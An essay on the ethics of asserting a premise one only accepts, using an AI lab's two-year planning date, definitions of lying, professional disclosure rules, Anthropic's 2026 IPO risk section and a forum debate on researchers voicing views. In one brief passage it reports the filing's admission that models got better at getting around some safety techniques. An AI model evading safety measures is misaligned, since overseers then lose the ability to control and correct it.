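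Sherman Kent, whom the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls the founder of intelligence analysis as a profession, wrote in 1964 that estimates should show readers what is certain knowledge and what is judgement. The agencies also had formal ways to challenge an assumption, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The committee found that nobody used them on the basic premise that Iraq had active weapons programmes, because nobody saw the need. This is the best argument for the review date, because a team that reviews its premises only when somebody has doubts won't review the ones everybody takes for granted.

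Nobody seems to have tested labels like these on working teams. A lab could easily do so by adding them to the planning documents of half its teams, chosen at random. Six months later, it could ask each team's newest members where their main planning dates came from and how likely those dates are. If newcomers on the labelled teams gave answers no closer to the original forecasts than newcomers on the other teams did, the labels would not be worth keeping.

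## Is it a lie to state a premise one only accepts?

Suppose Ruth's company asks her to give a public talk using slides that begin, "Powerful AI will arrive within two years." She takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that can automate AI research, so this is her team's planning date, but the slide doesn't label it as a planning assumption. She has worked from that date for months, but now she would be telling it to strangers.

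Ruth's colleagues Maya and Daniel have to present the same slides. Maya has studied the forecasts, gives the premise a 2% chance of being true, and believes it is false. Daniel, who works in communications, wrote the sentence because the company plans by it, and has never asked himself whether it is true. Ruth, who gives it a 30% chance, doubts it but regards the question as open. All three accept the premise in Cohen's sense.

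### Which of them is lying?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, Maya lies if she wants her audience to believe the slide. Ruth and Daniel don't lie, because neither believes the sentence is false.

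A sentence can be a lie even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. The prisoner still lied, and Maya will have lied too, even if powerful AI arrives on time.

Some philosophers think this definition is too narrow. Thomas Carson holds that a person can also lie by saying what she thinks is *probably* false or, in a wider version, what she doesn't believe. She must also *warrant* the statement, which means guaranteeing to the hearer that it is true. Ruth thinks the sentence is 70% likely to be false, so she would be lying if her talk counted as a guarantee. Carson's definition also requires the statement to be false, though he is willing to drop that condition. He probably should, since otherwise nobody could say until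 the end of 2028 whether Ruth had lied today. Roy Sorensen's shorter definition, "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe," covers Daniel too.

Andreas Stokke (2015) changes a different part of the definition. He uses Robert Stalnaker's idea of *common ground*, the information that people in a conversation take each other to accept for the purposes of the conversation. As Marsili (2021) explains it, a speaker asserts something by saying it and thereby proposing to add it to the common ground. On this account, speakers lie when they assert what they believe to be false, whether or not they hope to deceive anyone.

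The usual example is a student who has cheated in an exam. The dean knows it, and the student knows that he knows, but he punishes only students who confess, so she says, "I didn't cheat." She isn't trying to deceive him, so she isn't lying under the traditional definition. Most people would still call it a lie, and it counts as one under Stokke's definition.

| Definition | Maya (believes it is false) | Ruth (doubts it) | Daniel (has no view) |
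|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: a statement the speaker believes false and wants the hearer to believe | Lie, if she wants them to believe it | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Stokke: asserting what one believes false | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Carson, without the condition that the statement be false | Lie | Lie | Lie on the wider version |
| Sorensen: asserting what one does not believe | Lie | Lie | Lie |

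Stokke's definition gives an odd result inside Ruth's team, because common ground depends only on acceptance. Suppose Maya says in a planning meeting, "By December 2028 AI will be doing the research, so we need the tests finished by summer." She is proposing that everyone take the claim about AI for granted while they plan. Read literally, the definition makes this a lie, even though her colleagues all know she doesn't believe it.

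He has a way out. *The Limits of Acceptance* (Keiser, 2020) explains it with a joke the comedian Michelle Wolf told at the 2018 White House Correspondents' Dinner, that Donald Trump was so broke he had looked for foreign oil in his son's hair. Her listeners went along with this for the length of the joke and then returned to what they had accepted before. The joke became part of an *unofficial* common ground, and only a proposal to change the official common ground is an assertion. A planning meeting might work in the same way.

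However, Keiser objects that nobody has said precisely what makes a common ground official. The most concrete mark of assertion she finds in the account is that others can later repeat the claim, or take it for granted, without causing surprise. The two-year date passes that test every week, so it would count as asserted. The traditional definition fits the meeting better, since Maya isn't trying to make her colleagues believe anything about 2028.

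### What the audience will infer

Even if Ruth isn't lying, she may mislead people. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how strange it is to say, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." The two halves don't contradict each other, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. Similarly, if powerful AI arrives on time, "Powerful AI will arrive within two years, but I don't believe it will" will have been true of both the world and Ruth's opinion, but she could hardly say it on stage. The usual explanation of *Moore's paradox* is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed.

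Ruth's audience would hear only the first half. They would reasonably but wrongly conclude that she believes it, and probably also that someone in her position has seen good evidence for it.

In his 1992 book, Cohen argued that saying something doesn't always imply believing it, according to Saget and Guyomard (2008) in *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance*. People concede, admit and agree to things to get on with a discussion, which commits them to using the claim as a premise. Saget and Guyomard give the example of Laura, who returns to Berlin after two years away and suggests lunch at a restaurant she remembers as "Chez Dominique". Tom knows the restaurant has changed its name, but he says "OK" because they will both turn up at the right place.

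Cohen seems right about such cases, and Ruth's planning meeting is one of them. It would be normal to say there, "All right, December 2028. I don't believe it, but let's plan on it." But people usually concede a point after somebody else has raised it, so the hearers can recognise the concession. A premise on an opening slide doesn't respond to anything already said, so the audience can't recognise it that way. A speaker may well say something without believing it, but a stranger in the audience still has to be able to tell that the speaker is doing so.

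A rough test is therefore to imagine the speaker adding Moore's "but I don't believe it" to the statement, in front of the same audience. If that would sound normal, the audience wasn't taking the statement as the speaker's own belief. If it would sound absurd, they were, and a speaker who doesn't believe the statement is misleading them.

### People who may say what they don't believe

Some speakers seem to do nothing wrong when they assert something they don't believe. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey defends what she calls *selfless assertions*. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism because of her religious faith. Stella knows that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks her duty is to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she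 believes this is false. Another example is a doctor who stopped believing in vaccine science after a personal trauma but still tells patients that vaccines have no connection with autism.

Gaszczyk (2019), in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, quotes Lackey's three conditions for a selfless assertion. The speaker doesn't believe the claim, for reasons unrelated to evidence. She knows that all the available evidence strongly supports it. And she asserts it because of that evidence.

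Ruth doesn't meet these conditions. She doubts the two-year premise because the evidence for it is mixed. A colleague might meet them if he couldn't imagine a machine doing his job but recognised that forecasts and test results strongly suggested one soon would. He could report that conclusion in good conscience, because his listeners would be better off relying on the evidence than on his gut feeling.

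Philosophers disagree about whether Stella is lying. Gaszczyk notes that her statement is a lie on most recent definitions. Lackey's own definition requires an intention to be deceptive, which Stella need not have. Another defence is that she asserts only that, according to the best available evidence, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she does believe that.

Gaszczyk objects that hearers can't detect an unspoken hedge. If a meteorologist remarks that it is raining, her friends may know she means that the data suggest it, but strangers who overhear her will think she is simply saying that it is. Likewise, Ruth's teammates would understand an unspoken "for planning purposes," but a public audience would not. He adds that young children would feel cheated if they learned that their teacher didn't believe her own lesson. Perhaps they would, but they would have a stronger complaint if she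 had taught them creationism.

The permission is broader in research, because scientists often defend theories before anyone can be sure of them. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, the philosopher Will Fleisher gives the example of Greger Larson, an Oxford biologist whose team wrote that the evidence reveals a dual origin for domestic dogs. When a journalist asked Larson how confident he was, he said 7 out of 10, if he was being bold.

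Fleisher calls Larson's attitude to the theory *endorsement*. A researcher who endorses a theory commits to defending it and building on it to help the field make progress. Endorsement is a kind of acceptance, and it can be reasonable even if she thinks the theory is less than 50% likely to be true, for instance because it is easy to test or nobody else is working on it.

He distinguishes two uses of assertion in research. A biologist who reports the result of a DNA test expects her colleagues to believe her and add the result to the field's evidence, so she needs to be sure of it. When she concludes that dogs were domesticated twice, she expects colleagues to disagree and give their reasons, and she only needs to endorse the conclusion. Ruth could do both in a technical workshop. She would have to know that the model finished 40 of the 50 tasks before saying so, but she could offer "So AI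 will automate research within two years" as a claim for debate.

In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher replies to critics who find it insincere to assert a theory one endorses but does not believe. He thinks that sincerity means intending not to deceive, and that belief is only one of the attitudes it can require. A person who says "Go home!" while secretly wanting her guest to stay is insincere, even if she correctly believes that he will go. If everybody at a seminar understands that speakers may endorse their theories without believing them, a speaker who does so deceives no one.

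One critic, Elizabeth Jackson, finds it spineless to defend a theory on stage and then admit over drinks that one is about 40% confident in it. Fleisher thinks the commitment is sincere partly because it is limited to research. That seems fair when the audience can also find out how confident the speaker is, but Ruth's public audience hears only the talk.

Fleisher doesn't extend this permission to everything a researcher says. He thinks people should go by their beliefs and credences when betting, doing engineering or advising on public policy. Ruth also doesn't strictly *endorse* the two-year premise, because her team adopted it as a precaution, and endorsement rests mainly on reasons related to advancing knowledge.

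In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) defend a similar freedom for scientific papers. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of neutral pairs of particles. He knew that the evidence as a whole was against him. In a private letter of 1910 he called the neutral pair "the best model to be devised at present" and said he had no right to claim more.

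Bragg's theory was wrong, but publishing it was useful. He used high-energy X-rays, which behaved like particles, while his critic Charles Barkla used low-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Their conflicting published results led physicists to work out that the production method affected the X-rays' energy. If Bragg had waited until he believed his theory, the conflict might have taken longer to appear.

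Dang and Bright also argue that requiring scientists to believe what they publish would keep those who know how often bold new claims fail from publishing such claims, while ignorant and arrogant scientists could continue. Fleisher adds that the rule would give researchers a motive to talk themselves into their claims. A lab would create the same motive if it let only staff who believed its claims give its talks, and the experiments with debaters and law students suggest that some staff would soon convince themselves.

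Dang and Bright, like Fleisher, exclude statements to the public and to policy-makers. They warn of "disastrous misunderstandings" if people read scientific papers as reports to government. This mistake is easy to make with AI labs' technical reports, because rival researchers, journalists and officials all read them. Fleisher calls it *context collapse* when a speaker's actual audience differs from the intended one.

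Spokespeople are the last group with a claim to permission. Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher who studies collective action, holds that a group's members give a spokesperson her role, and that when she announces something in that role, the group counts as announcing it. Her private opinion then matters about as little as that of an interpreter, who doesn't lie when she translates "I am innocent" for a man she thinks is guilty.

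This works only if the audience knows which role the speaker is in. If the organisers introduce Ruth as a leading safety researcher, people will trust the slide because of her expertise. Even if the account shows that the statement is the company's, it doesn't show that the statement is honest. If the company doesn't believe the sentence, it may be lying, and a spokesperson who knows this is helping it to lie. Anyone who spoke for the tobacco company in Lackey's example was in this position, since its directors privately agreed that smoking was harmful.

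### Does a professional role change what counts as a lie?

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum discusses lawyers who try to make a jury believe something they themselves think is false. Such a lawyer may say, as people in adversarial professions often do, that she isn't deceiving anybody because her profession calls the act something else, such as zealous advocacy. Applbaum can agree that it is zealous advocacy, but he argues that it is still deception. The rules of her profession may give her a good reason to deceive the jury, but she still has to justify doing so.

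Suppose Maya tells a reporter that powerful AI will arrive within two years, and later explains to Ruth that she was "representing the company's position". She was, but she was also lying, because she was trying to make the reporter believe something she thinks has only a 2% chance of being true. If she thinks a false alarm will benefit the public, she can try to defend the lie on that ground, but working in communications doesn't justify it.

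Roles and customs do sometimes change what an act is, so Applbaum's argument may seem to prove too much. A baseball player who steals second base hasn't committed theft. Carson describes two hardened negotiators, each of whom knows that the other routinely misstates his limits. Carson thinks that a negotiator who says "That is the highest I can go" in this setting isn't guaranteeing that it's true, and so isn't lying. A servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" may be using a polite code that both understand.

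These examples are compatible with Applbaum's argument. The negotiator's statement isn't a lie because the other negotiator knows not to rely on it, but it would be a lie if he said the same thing to a trusting first-time buyer. So a professional custom can keep a statement from being a lie when the *hearer* knows the custom. The defence lawyer's closing speech passes this test fairly well, because jurors know what defence lawyers do, but Maya's reporter doesn't know how AI labs use planning dates.

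Defenders of professional advocacy can point to its results. Courts may reach better verdicts when each side argues its hardest, and Dang and Bright's case for bold papers depends on similar competition between scientists. But this competition requires opponents who can check the claims. The prosecution sees the same evidence as the defence, and Barkla could do his own X-ray experiments, whereas outsiders who doubt a lab's forecast can't examine its unreleased models. Even in court, good results would justify the lawyer's deception without showing that she hadn't deceived anybody, so Applbaum could accept this reply and keep his argument.

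The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder case from Jennifer Saul, in which people in a totalitarian state may have to repeat official claims that nobody believes, to listeners who know that nobody believes them. Saul thinks it is unclear whether they are lying. Something similar could happen in a company whose staff had all stopped believing the house view but still recited it at meetings. It would be awkward for an AI lab to argue that its warnings weren't lies because nobody took them seriously, since they would then be useless as warnings.

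### One sentence, three audiences

In a planning meeting, Ruth can say, "Powerful AI will arrive within two years," without misleading anyone, because her teammates know that the date is an assumption and why they chose it. They probably also know that she doesn't believe it. Maya and Daniel could say it there too, though on Stokke's definition Maya avoids lying only if the meeting's common ground is unofficial. But everyone in the room has to know that the date is an assumption. A new hire who joins that morning may take the same sentence as a forecast, and Ruth would then have misled him.

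The public takes the same words as an expert's forecast. When Maya says them to the public, she lies under all four definitions, assuming she wants people to believe her. Ruth and Daniel lie under the broader definitions and mislead under the narrower ones. Daniel has no contrary opinion to hide, but he invites people to rely on a claim he has never checked. A student who chose a career because of it would have as much reason to be angry with him as with Ruth.

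A legislator relies on the sentence more heavily. She has asked Ruth to testify because Ruth knows things she doesn't, and she will make decisions for people who never heard the testimony. Suppose the legislator thinks powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and decides to average her estimate with Ruth's. If Ruth states the sentence without qualification, the legislator may reasonably take her to be about 90% sure. If Ruth says 30%, the legislator will use that number instead.

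| What Ruth says | What the legislator takes Ruth's credence to be | The legislator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI will arrive within two years." | 90% | (20 + 90) ÷ 2 = 55% |
| "I think there's a 30% chance." | 30% | (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25% |

Suppose the legislator is considering an expensive bill that is worth passing only if the chance is above 40%. She votes for it after hearing the flat sentence and against it after hearing Ruth's credence. Ruth could therefore change the law without saying anything she believes to be false. If the bill were a cheap precaution, worth passing if the chance is above 10%, the legislator would vote for it either way, and Ruth would gain nothing by sounding sure.

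Some legislators probably expect companies to exaggerate, as the hardened negotiators expect of each other. But a legislator who halves every lab's estimate will also cut Ruth's honest 30% to 15%, so the habit of exaggerating reduces honest witnesses' influence. Carson's exception also requires each negotiator to know that the other is cynical, and a witness at a public hearing can't know that about everyone who will read the transcript.

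### What a few more words change

Ruth could avoid most of the problem by changing the sentence.

| Wording | What she asserts | Does she believe it? | What the hearer may still wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI will arrive within two years." | A forecast | No | That she is confident, and has evidence |
| "We are planning on powerful AI within two years." | A fact about her team's plans | Yes | That the team thinks it likely |
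| "The company's view is that powerful AI will arrive within two years." | A fact about the house view | Only if the company has adopted it as a forecast | That she agrees |
| "We plan on two years because being unprepared would be costly. I think the chance is about 30%." | The plan, the reason for it and her credence | Yes | Very little |

"We are planning on" makes the sentence about the team rather than the future, so Ruth can add "but I don't believe it will happen" without sounding absurd. Blečić (2020), in *Bending and Stretching the Definition of Lying*, notes that Stokke doesn't think a person can lie merely by implying something. On Stokke's account, then, the new sentence can't be a lie about when AI will arrive.

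A true answer can still mislead. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks," she says. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If a legislator asks Ruth whether *she* expects powerful AI within two years and Ruth replies that her whole team is planning on it, her answer misleads in the same way.

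Saying "the company's view is" adds distance in another way. *Making Space to Sensemake* (Conlin and Scherr, 2015) examines how physics students soften their claims by hedging, quoting, joking or turning them into questions. One student, Bree, read her written answer aloud in a sing-song voice, which let her share it without seeming to stand behind it. Conlin and Scherr found that this kind of distance helped groups discuss ideas, because the others could reject a suggestion without rejecting the person who made it. Attributing the view to the company has the same advantage for Ruth, and it lets a listener ask what she herself thinks.

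But naming a source can also strengthen a claim, as "research has proven" does. A legislator who knows that the lab has unreleased models may give "the company's view" more weight than Ruth's opinion. The phrase may also be inaccurate, because Ruth's team chose the two-year date for its own planning and the company may never have adopted it as a forecast.

Changing "will" to "could" is the cheapest edit, and it is nearly worthless, since Maya could then say the sentence truthfully at 2%.

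If Ruth does give the company's view, the legislator may ask whether she shares it. On the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so Ruth could decline to answer without lying. She could also truthfully say that she is there to speak for the company. The legislator might guess from either reply that Ruth disagrees, but wouldn't learn that Ruth's own figure is 30%.

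## What must people who speak for an employer say about their own views?

Ruth can decline to tell a legislator her own view without lying, but whether she should be free to decline is a harder question. Other people who speak for somebody else have official rules about this. American trial lawyers may not give their own opinion of a case, while stock analysts must give theirs. A company selling shares may keep its opinions to itself, but investors can sue it if it states one it doesn't hold.

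### Lawyers may not vouch

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which US states adopt with changes. An ethics course from ACC (2022), an association of company lawyers, includes Rule 3.4(e), which bars a lawyer at trial from stating "a personal opinion as to the justness of a cause", on whether a witness is believable or on whether the accused is guilty. She also may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts unless testifying. So a defence lawyer can argue that the evidence leaves room for doubt, but she can't tell the jury that she believes her client.

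The rule against vouching also binds lawyers who sincerely believe their clients. One reason is that a lawyer's opinion would work like evidence, but the other side couldn't cross-examine her about it. Another is that if lawyers could vouch, those who believed their clients would do it, and jurors would soon take silence as a sign of guilt. Because nobody may vouch, jurors can't infer anything from a lawyer's silence, and she can defend a man she thinks is guilty without revealing that opinion.

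According to a comment in the rules that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, court filings ordinarily present the client's assertions, so a lawyer doesn't have to vouch for them. But she must not let the court rely on evidence she knows is false. If she asserts something on her own knowledge, as in a sworn statement, she must know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

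### Analysts must certify

Stock analysts at investment banks publish recommendations to buy or sell companies' shares. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, the banks also earned large fees from many of the same companies, which gave their analysts a reason to rate them generously. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released emails in which Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's star internet analyst, privately called one company a "piece of junk" while his published rating was favourable.

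Merrill paid $100 million that year. In 2003 ten firms settled similar charges for about $1.4 billion, and Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry without admitting wrongdoing.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Analyst Certification in 2003. In every research report, the analyst must certify that the views in it "accurately reflect" her personal views and state whether any of her pay is tied to the specific recommendation. Firms must collect similar certificates for analysts' public appearances, such as television interviews.

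An investor reads a rating as an expert's judgement, and Blodget's reports gave him no reason to read it differently. That is why the rule for analysts is the opposite of the rule for lawyers. Neither Ruth nor Daniel, who has no view, could sign such a certificate for a slide that reads, "Powerful AI will arrive within two years." But the certificate doesn't show how confident the signer is, which matters for forecasts. An analyst who is 55% sure that a share is a good buy can sign it as honestly as one who is 95% sure.

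### When a company writes "we believe"

Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares to the public in 2005. In the registration statement it had to file before the sale, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that "we believe" always states at least one fact, which is that the speaker holds the belief. If a company says this without holding the belief, the statement is false, and the company may owe damages.

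The Court also thought that a sincere opinion could mislead by leaving things out. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company has looked into the matter, so the statement may be misleading if the company never asked a lawyer or knew that the government disagreed. The company doesn't have to list every doubt, though. In one of the Court's examples, it may leave out a single junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

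The ruling leaves unclear what it takes for a company to hold a belief. Priya's team wrote "we believe" about the danger of theft, though none of its three members believed it. The sentence is sincere on Gilbert's account but not on a summative one. Courts have often asked what the officers who made or approved a statement thought, which is close to a summative account that counts only the operative members. Under that approach, Priya's team would be in trouble if the sentence appeared in a registration statement.

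| Speaker | What the listener knows | Rule about the speaker's own view | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial lawyer | She is there to argue one side | She may not state it | The other side, and clients whose lawyers doubt them |
| Stock analyst | She is an expert giving a judgement | She must certify that the report matches it | Investors who rely on her judgement |
| Company selling shares | It knows far more than they do | It may stay silent, but a belief it states must be sincere and have a proper basis | Investors who rely on the company's knowledge |

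Jurors need the least disclosure because they know the lawyer's role and an opposing lawyer is there to answer her. The closest equivalent at a lab is a lobbyist whom everyone in the room knows to be one. A safety researcher invited to a conference for her expertise is much more like the analyst, even if the company wrote her slides. When a legislature asks her to testify, she is a witness, and the lawyer's rule makes an exception for witnesses.

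### What Anthropic told investors

*Omnicare* became directly relevant to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, published on 26 October, has a risk section of 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence on extinction in full. Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if somebody misuses or weaponizes it or lets it act with a high degree of autonomy.

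Read literally, the sentence asserts only that some people are concerned, so a company whose directors all thought the danger was imaginary could truthfully write it. Anthropic states its hopes as its own beliefs: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the economy. In a copy that Reuters saw a month earlier, it also said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). An investor who doubted Anthropic's sincerity could therefore challenge its optimism under *Omnicare*, but the sentence about people's concerns states no belief about extinction for him to challenge.

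Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk comes up briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. Its staff say more in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger put it above 10% for the next ten years. As chief executive, Amodei has to sign the registration statement, which mentions the risk to investors without a number, though he has given one in public.

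The criticism of that sentence is fair, but it applies less to the rest of the filing. Mills reports that Anthropic tells investors in its own voice that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. The Straits Times article points out that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors about human extinction.

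The passive voice may be more accurate. Amodei's 10% to 25% is his own credence, and a company with thousands of employees doesn't have a credence unless it adopts one. If Carlsmith was right that Anthropic's typical leader was less worried than he was, the people who approved the filing might not have believed the statement "we believe there is a substantial chance of extinction."

Anthropic also has a self-interested reason to write "concerns have been raised". It warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), and it fears "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It would have reason to use this wording whatever its leaders think, so the wording is poor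 evidence of what they believe. It would be better evidence if Anthropic had added that its chief executive has publicly estimated the risk at 10% to 25% and that its leaders disagree about the figure, if they do.

### Speaking in a personal capacity

Carlsmith agreed on terms for his public writing with Anthropic before he started working there. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work, such as his contributions to the document that sets out Claude's character. He may write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that Anthropic's communications staff have not approved the writing. He also agreed to keep those staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI.

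He thought that even under these terms, confidential information and a busy schedule might reduce what he wrote, and that readers would scrutinize him differently once he worked for a lab. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct or to speak up each time he disagreed with it.

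The phrase "in a personal capacity", which Samuel Marks used when he wrote about the risk of extinction, has a more limited effect. It makes clear whose view readers are getting, and it lets the company say that it never adopted that view. It also holds the speaker to a higher standard. When Ruth presents the company's slides, she can at least argue that she is only passing on the company's view. If she says, "Speaking personally, I expect powerful AI within two years," she can no longer argue that, and her audience can reasonably think she believes it.

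Readers can't tell from a disclaimer that the views are the speaker's own what the speaker left out, or whether anyone at the company saw the text first. Carlsmith told his readers that he had shown his post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers. Most disclaimers don't include that much. The disclaimer also doesn't make the speaker independent. People listen to Marks partly because he works at Anthropic, and he kept working there after he posted.

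Analysts have to disclose any link between their pay and their recommendation, and a lab researcher's shares raise a similar question. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic's shares for now and keep thinking about it, and he said so publicly. In the discussion of his post, one participant thought a warning might sound more credible from somebody whose shares would lose value because of it, but mainly to colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already suspect that its warnings are marketing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic in late November as a public company worth $1 trillion, so that suspicion is unlikely to fade.

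### Should lab researchers volunteer their views?

A 2025 post on an online forum for people worried about AI argued that keeping quiet can also be wrong. It said that safety-minded lab employees who think the race to build advanced AI could end in extinction, and who would prefer a worldwide ban, should say so publicly even while they keep working at the lab. It also urged them to press their employers to promise that nobody will suffer for speaking out. Outsiders, it argued, should praise those who speak and be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who join a lab and don't.

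The post mainly argued that a government that wants to stop the race needs to know that many of the people in it would be glad to stop. If each of them keeps quiet because a ban looks unlikely, it will keep looking unlikely. The post also warned that working at a lab slowly changes people, and that someone who has stated her view publicly is harder to change.

A Google DeepMind researcher gave the fullest reply. He didn't think a ban was politically achievable, and he thought calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. He asked readers to consider that silent employees might simply disagree with the post.

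He also said that a large company lets employees talk to journalists and go on podcasts if it trusts them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that its communications department often insists on the right to edit an episode. Someone who breaks that trust probably won't lose her job, but she may lose permission to give interviews. He considered this ordinary corporate caution and no sign that a company was unsafe. The people who approve interviews are responsible for avoiding bad publicity, and mostly don't decide how to train models. His own practice was to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile.

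His main critic asked only that researchers mention in passing, before or after an hour on technical work, that the whole situation is mad and that stopping would be better. The critic thought that people who hear nothing but cheerful technical conversations come away believing the scientists have things under control. He also thought that if a company would withdraw permission to speak over one such remark, its safety researchers were helping it look responsible and should consider working elsewhere.

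The DeepMind researcher conceded that someone who watched a recent interview of his might draw wrong conclusions about his views. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting. He suggested that audiences assume anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

Jurors make a similar correction for lawyers, and they know which way to correct because a defence lawyer will always make her client look more innocent than she may think he is. Advice to be wary works less well for a lab researcher, because it helps only if people agree on which way to correct what he says. Sceptics who think labs exaggerate the danger to impress investors will correct his words downward, while his critic thinks they should correct them upward.

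Several lab employees replied to the post with their own views. One at OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe was really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Many readers thanked him. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with every word. Another OpenAI employee opposed a ban or a pause but thought labs needed a culture in which colleagues could call for one. An Anthropic employee who regularly criticized the race inside the company hadn't suffered socially for it, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

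A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, and in hindsight often couldn't find anything concrete that had justified it. A written policy can't easily remove that kind of fear, because no rule caused it.

The DeepMind researcher also doubted that more than 50 lab employees would publicly ask for everyone, themselves included, to be shut down. The 1,324 signatures on the July 2026 letter don't prove him wrong, since the signers asked for ways to slow AI down, not for a halt. But they show that lab staff will speak in large numbers when the request is moderate and their bosses agree.

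### What silence shows

How much an outsider can learn from a researcher's silence depends on how risky it was for her to speak. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers would prefer a worldwide halt. If they can say so freely and 24 of them do, 6 of the 76 silent researchers want a halt, or about 8%. If speaking is risky and only 3 of the 30 do it, 27 of the 97 silent researchers want a halt, or about 28%, which is close to the 30% among all the researchers. The post's advice to be sceptical of silent people therefore makes sense when researchers can speak freely, but very little sense when speaking is risky.

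Pressure to speak would cause the opposite problem. One commenter warned that once safety researchers had a norm of making such statements, their peers would push them into saying more than they believed. Suppose that 24 of those who want a halt call for one, and 20 of the other 70 join in to keep their friends' respect. Only 24 of the 44 speakers, or 55%, would mean it. Courts avoid both problems by forbidding lawyers to vouch at all. If labs did the same, the public would lose a lot, because jurors also hear from witnesses, but few people other than those who work on unreleased models can tell the public about them.

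When someone hasn't signed a public statement, outsiders can easily and wrongly assume that the person is unconcerned. A reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed one calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. His essay had argued for something very similar. He answered that he had got stuck on the condition about public support, wanted to think it through, and might still sign.

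Emphasis is harder to judge than silence. If Ruth spends 55 minutes of a podcast on new tests and five on the chance that they won't be enough, every sentence can be true and her listeners can still come away more optimistic than she is. A disclaimer about whose opinion she is giving won't correct that. The part of *Omnicare* about omissions has no legal force for a podcast, but it offers a rough standard, which is whether a reasonable listener would feel misled on learning what the speaker knew. By that standard, a speaker could leave out one junior colleague's doubts but couldn't call the company's tests adequate while knowing that the head of the safety team thinks they aren't.

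Ruth also has to decide how to answer when an interviewer asks whether she agrees with her company. If she says "yes" whenever she agrees and "I'd rather not comment" whenever she doesn't, regular listeners will soon learn that "I'd rather not comment" means she disagrees. She can decline every such question, as a lawyer would, and say at the start that she is there only to present the company's position. Or she can answer every one. For the two-year premise, a short answer is enough: "It's our planning date. I'd put it at about 30%."
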